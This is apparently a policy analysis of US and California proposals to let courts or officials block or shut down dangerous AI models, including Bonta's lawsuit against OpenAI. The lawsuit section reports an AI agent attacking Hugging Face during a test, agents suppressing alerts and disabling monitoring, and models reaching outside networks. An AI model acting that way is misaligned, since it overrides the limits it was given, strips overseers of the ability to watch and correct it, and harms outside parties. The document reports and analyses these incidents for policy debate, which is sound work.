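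The judge might also be answering a different question. Courts reviewing a federal agency's decision usually ask whether it was lawful and reasonable given the evidence the agency had, not whether they would have decided the same way. Under Anthropic's process, a judge hearing the attorney general's request would weigh the evidence for the first time. Congress could narrow this difference by telling courts to review a block afresh, but Rozen's account does not specify a standard.

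A company could ask the court to suspend the block during the case, but it would ordinarily have to show that it was likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. A government seeking an urgent injunction must show much the same things, so the Senate proposal would largely move that burden from the government to the company.

Letting officials act before a hearing is most valuable when users can download a dangerous model and keep it, because even a release that lasts only until the hearing may be too long. The disadvantage is that a company may never get a useful hearing. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and a federal lawsuit can easily take longer. A company losing customers every day might accept the government's conditions even if it thought it would eventually win.

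A right to sue also does little to help a company that doesn't know why officials blocked its model. The government did not publish its reasons in June. The Senate proposal would protect developers from arbitrary decisions only if officials gave their reasons, at least to the company and the judge. Secret national security evidence would make that harder.

The Senate proposal is narrower than the October letter in one respect. Rozen describes it as a power over releases, so it would not have covered the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

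### The AI Kill Switch Act

The House's AI Kill Switch Act, from July, is aimed at models that are already running. It would let US officials order the shutdown of those that put human life or the economy at risk. The Senate proposal would instead stop a model from reaching the public.

The House bill, as Rozen summarises it, covers a much broader range of risks than the near-term catastrophe in Anthropic's letter. Read literally, a risk to human life could mean a risk to one person. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice might qualify, although SB 53 would not treat that as a catastrophic risk. A risk to the economy is even vaguer, and could include anything from a cyberattack on banks to trading software that worsens a stock market crash. The bill's own definitions may be narrower than Rozen's short summary suggests.

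Rozen does not mention a court in connection with the bill, so officials would apparently make the first decision, as in the Senate proposal and the November report.

### Where the federal proposals stand

Neither the Senate proposal nor the AI Kill Switch Act appears to have become law. Rozen reported that Congress left for its pre-election break shortly after the September debate and that senators had not moved forward by 28 October. No later action on either has come to light. Rozen calls the Senate proposal legislation under debate but names no sponsors, so it may never have been formally introduced.

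Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities. The law firm WilmerHale put the incomplete count at 256 Democrats to 169 Republicans in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that AI will top the new Congress's agenda and that state and federal legislation on it will increase sharply.

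Those majorities could not override a presidential veto on their own, which takes two-thirds of each chamber (290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes). President Trump has shown little interest in binding safety rules, but he might find the Senate proposal easier to accept than a federal version of Anthropic's process. His administration had already blocked two models without asking a judge, and the Senate proposal would give it explicit authority to act first.

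## Has California acted on the proposal?

As of 8 December 2026, California had not given its attorney general the power that Anthropic proposed. A search found no law, executive order or regulation that creates it, and no published description of a pending bill includes it.

The Legislature had little chance to act. Its 2026 session ended on 31 August, and Newsom's deadline to sign bills was 30 September, both before Anthropic wrote its letter. The newly elected Legislature did not meet until 7 December, and Newsom did not call a special session, which was the only way to pass a law before then. The absence of a law is therefore poor evidence of what legislators think of the proposal.

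Newsom could not have created the power on his own, because it requires a statute. A state agency could not have created it by regulation either, because neither SB 53 nor SB 813 lets an agency block a model. The state's latest signed order on AI safety appears to be from September, before the letter.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October | Anthropic dates its letter to Newsom |
| 27 October | Politico reports the letter; an Assembly committee holds its hearing on SB 53 |
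| 16 November | Attorney General Rob Bonta sues OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face |
| 18 November | The Government Operations Agency publishes the November report |
| 23 November | Newsom says he would "love" to call a special session but needs a partner |
| 1 December | Newsom says he will issue another executive order the following week |
| 7 December | The new Legislature meets, and senators introduce AI safety bills |
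| 8 December | Still no sign of the new order or a special session |

### Newsom's last weeks in office

Under the state constitution, a new governor takes office on the Monday after 1 January, so Newsom's term ends on 4 January 2027. On 8 December he had 27 days left in office.

An ordinary bill was very unlikely to become law in that time. The state constitution bars committees and both houses from acting on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three quarters of a house's members vote to waive the rule. For the bills introduced on 7 December, the wait ends on 7 January, three days after Newsom leaves office.

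That rule does not apply in a special session, although legislators must still publish a bill in its final form 72 hours before they vote on it. Even so, 27 days would be fast. In 2024, Newsom called a special session on petrol prices on 31 August and signed the resulting law on 14 October, 44 days later. Legislators acting on Anthropic's proposal would also have to settle who may shut down an AI model.

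Newsom told the Sacramento Press Club on 23 November that he was "ready to go" on new AI safety laws and wanted to do something that "actually would produce a result", according to The San Francisco Focal's *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). He wanted legislative leaders' support before calling a special session because legislators who attend one do not have to pass anything. No leader had publicly committed by 26 November.

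By 1 December, Newsom looked less likely to call a special session. He still considered one the ideal route, but Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would more probably call it, if he decided the state needed one. A law passed in a session that ended on 3 January would take effect in early April unless a two-thirds vote made it urgent.

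Like AVERI, the grassroots campaign AI Special Session wants Newsom to move sooner. In *Newsom*, it asks the governor to call legislators into a special session before he leaves office, and asks them to cap automated AI research immediately. The campaign disagrees with the November report about the cap, quoting its statement that "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The report would instead give the state a standby power to use once such research creates a material risk of catastrophe.

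Newsom's promised executive order would be a smaller step. He said it would let agencies "fast-track their administrative work" on laws he expected to pass within a few months. An agency could, for instance, start drafting safety standards or recruiting technical staff before it had the authority to enforce anything. Designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) faster would also help if the state later adopted Anthropic's process. But Becerra could withdraw the order.

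When a reporter asked Newsom whether he was trying to influence the next administration, he bristled and said he was doing his job "so we can land the damn plane".

### The bills before the new Legislature

Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the November report. He did not name the lawmakers, but Lost Coast Outpost pointed to proposals by Senators Josh Becker and Jerry McNerney. Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, announced his bill on 4 December in the video *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* and introduced it three days later as the Keeping Human Control of AI Act.

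This is the "speed limits" bill that Bonta supports. Its other sponsors are the Secure AI Project and Encode, whose general counsel, Nathan Calvin, had attacked Anthropic's federal draft in October. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), leading developers would have to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they devote to safety and how much to making models more capable, and independent evaluators would check the figures. The bill would cap the share of computing power a company could use for recursive self-improvement and require companies to wait before using a new model internally to train others. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them.

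The bill gives the main decisions to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not to Bonta's own office, and that office would review the cap and the waiting period every three months. According to a second article, The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), the emergency services office could act if AI were advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. It could limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate that research, make developers spend a percentage of their computing power on reducing risks, or delay the internal use of new models. Neither article mentions a judge.

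The two articles differ on when the limits would start, which the bill's text should settle. According to the first, developers would have to comply with a cap from the first day, and officials would then adjust it. According to the second, the office would step in only after certain findings and might work out an alternative with the industry, so developers might never face a limit.

Both versions of the bill would restrict a method of research rather than a particular dangerous model, as would the cap in the November report. The bill overlaps with Anthropic's proposal when a new model's main danger is that it will speed up research inside the company. In that case, the emergency services office could delay the model's use under the bill, and a judge could forbid it under Anthropic's process.

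McNerney has two measures of his own. One would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement, which goes further than the standby power in the November report. The other, which resembles the Assure Act, would require the evaluators that SB 813 established to oversee AI development continuously.

Legislators could still amend any of these bills to provide for a court order, either in place of an agency's decision or as a check on it. Committees can take the bills up from January, and the regular session runs until September 2027. Becerra, who has promised "real shutdown authority", would then decide whether to sign. A bill would not take effect until 1 January 2028, more than 14 months after Anthropic's letter, unless legislators pass it as an urgency measure.

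### What California can already ask a court for

The attorney general already has some ways to ask a judge to restrain an AI company, though the Legislature designed none of them for dangerous models.

California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Violating almost any other law counts as "unlawful". SB 53 itself offers only fines against a developer that ignores its own published safety framework, but the attorney general could argue that this is also an unlawful business practice and ask a judge to order the developer to follow the framework. The argument appears to be untested, and it would not help against a company that followed a weak framework. In that case, the attorney general would have to argue that the company's conduct was "unfair", and California courts still disagree about what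 that word means.

Public nuisance law is broader. A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of many people, such as smoke from a factory, and a court can order whoever is responsible to stop it. Lawyers have stretched the idea to cover products, but such cases can be very slow. Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead paint in 2000, and the case ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement.

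Under either law, a judge can act before trial in urgent cases, first with a temporary restraining order and then with a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues. In principle, California could already ask a court to stop a company from running a dangerous model, but it would have to quickly persuade the judge that an old, general law allows such an order.

### Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI

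Bonta is now testing some of these laws. He sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November over its agent's July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that the resulting danger to infrastructure, institutions and the public makes the company a public nuisance under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also alleges that its promises about safety and security were deceptive. Boone does not name the statutes behind the deception claim, but California attorneys general usually bring such claims under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's false advertising law.

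Boone's account of the claims does not include SB 53, perhaps partly because of the gap in the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Bonta said at the launch of Becker's bill that his office was monitoring compliance with SB 53, so a separate case under that law remains possible.

Bonta wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its business practices and to give up any profits from the risky ones. Boone mentions no request to stop OpenAI from developing or releasing models, or for an urgent order before trial. The effect on development would depend on which changes the judge ordered. Telling OpenAI not to test its models' hacking skills until it had a more secure test environment would limit development for a while, but if the judge only required more accurate public statements, OpenAI could keep building models as before.

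Much of the evidence Boone describes comes from OpenAI. Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. In December, he said OpenAI had acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks. He also says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent.

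Building a case from companies' own disclosures is awkward because it makes a company that publishes its failures easier to sue than one that stays quiet. The state would depend less on what companies choose to admit if outside evaluators had guaranteed access.

In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said Bonta appeared to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. Anthropic's disclosures support his point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. But a shared problem is a better argument for regulating the whole industry than for dismissing the case, because other companies' failures would not make OpenAI's safeguards adequate or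 its promises true.

Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If he is right, someone could have raised the alarm before July, but his office began investigating only after the attack.

### Florida's lawsuit and the nonprofits' lawsuit

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, about seven weeks before OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack. SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that it was the first US state to do so. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that ChatGPT harms its users and that OpenAI and Altman ignored safety warnings and put children at great risk. Boone reports that by mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot.

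Florida's case is about a product that millions of people already use, so a judge can decide it by looking at what happened to those people and what OpenAI told them. Bonta's lawsuit is about what an unreleased model did during a test, so it is closer to the dangers Anthropic wanted courts to address. Both states allege that OpenAI misled people, and neither would have to prove that a catastrophe was near.

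Four nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, seeking to freeze frontier AI development because of the risk of cyberattacks and catastrophe (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). Of the three lawsuits, this one comes closest to seeking the halt to development in Anthropic's letter.

A freeze would be far broader than the order Anthropic proposed, because it would stop work at five companies, not just on one model. An attorney general can sue on behalf of the public, but private groups such as the nonprofits generally have to show that the defendant has harmed them in some particular way, or soon will. A danger that threatens everyone equally may not qualify.

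### What a new power would add

Bonta's case depends on showing that OpenAI deceived people or created a public nuisance. A law based on the October letter would let a court act on the danger itself. For example, a developer could publish test results showing that its new model can help amateurs make a biological weapon, then announce a release date, all without deceiving anyone. The attorney general could call the planned release a nuisance, but a judge would have to apply nuisance law to a harm that had not happened, from a kind of product that courts have barely considered. Under the proposed power, the judge would only have to decide whether the risk was serious and close enough.

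The law Bonta is using fits the Hugging Face attack better than Anthropic's proposal does. Weak safeguards and misleading promises can be illegal even when the damage is modest, but a break-in at one company might never meet the proposal's test of near-term catastrophe. Replacing existing lawsuits with Anthropic's process would therefore leave a gap, though nothing in the press accounts of the letter suggests that the company wanted to replace them.

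A specific statute could also make it easier to get an order quickly. The California Supreme Court held in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) that when a government enforces a law that expressly provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, and a developer about to lose its main product would try to show that. Bonta might already be able to claim the same advantage under the Unfair Competition Law, but he would first have to show that the law covers the conduct he wants to stop.

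The new power would also get evidence to the state earlier. Under Anthropic's process, an evaluator's report could reach the attorney general while a model was still in testing, whereas investigators in the OpenAI case had to reconstruct what went wrong.

A court order of this kind would not make a company pay for past conduct. But if the judge in San Francisco makes OpenAI hand over profits, other developers will have a financial reason to secure their tests, including tests of models that no evaluator would consider a catastrophic risk.
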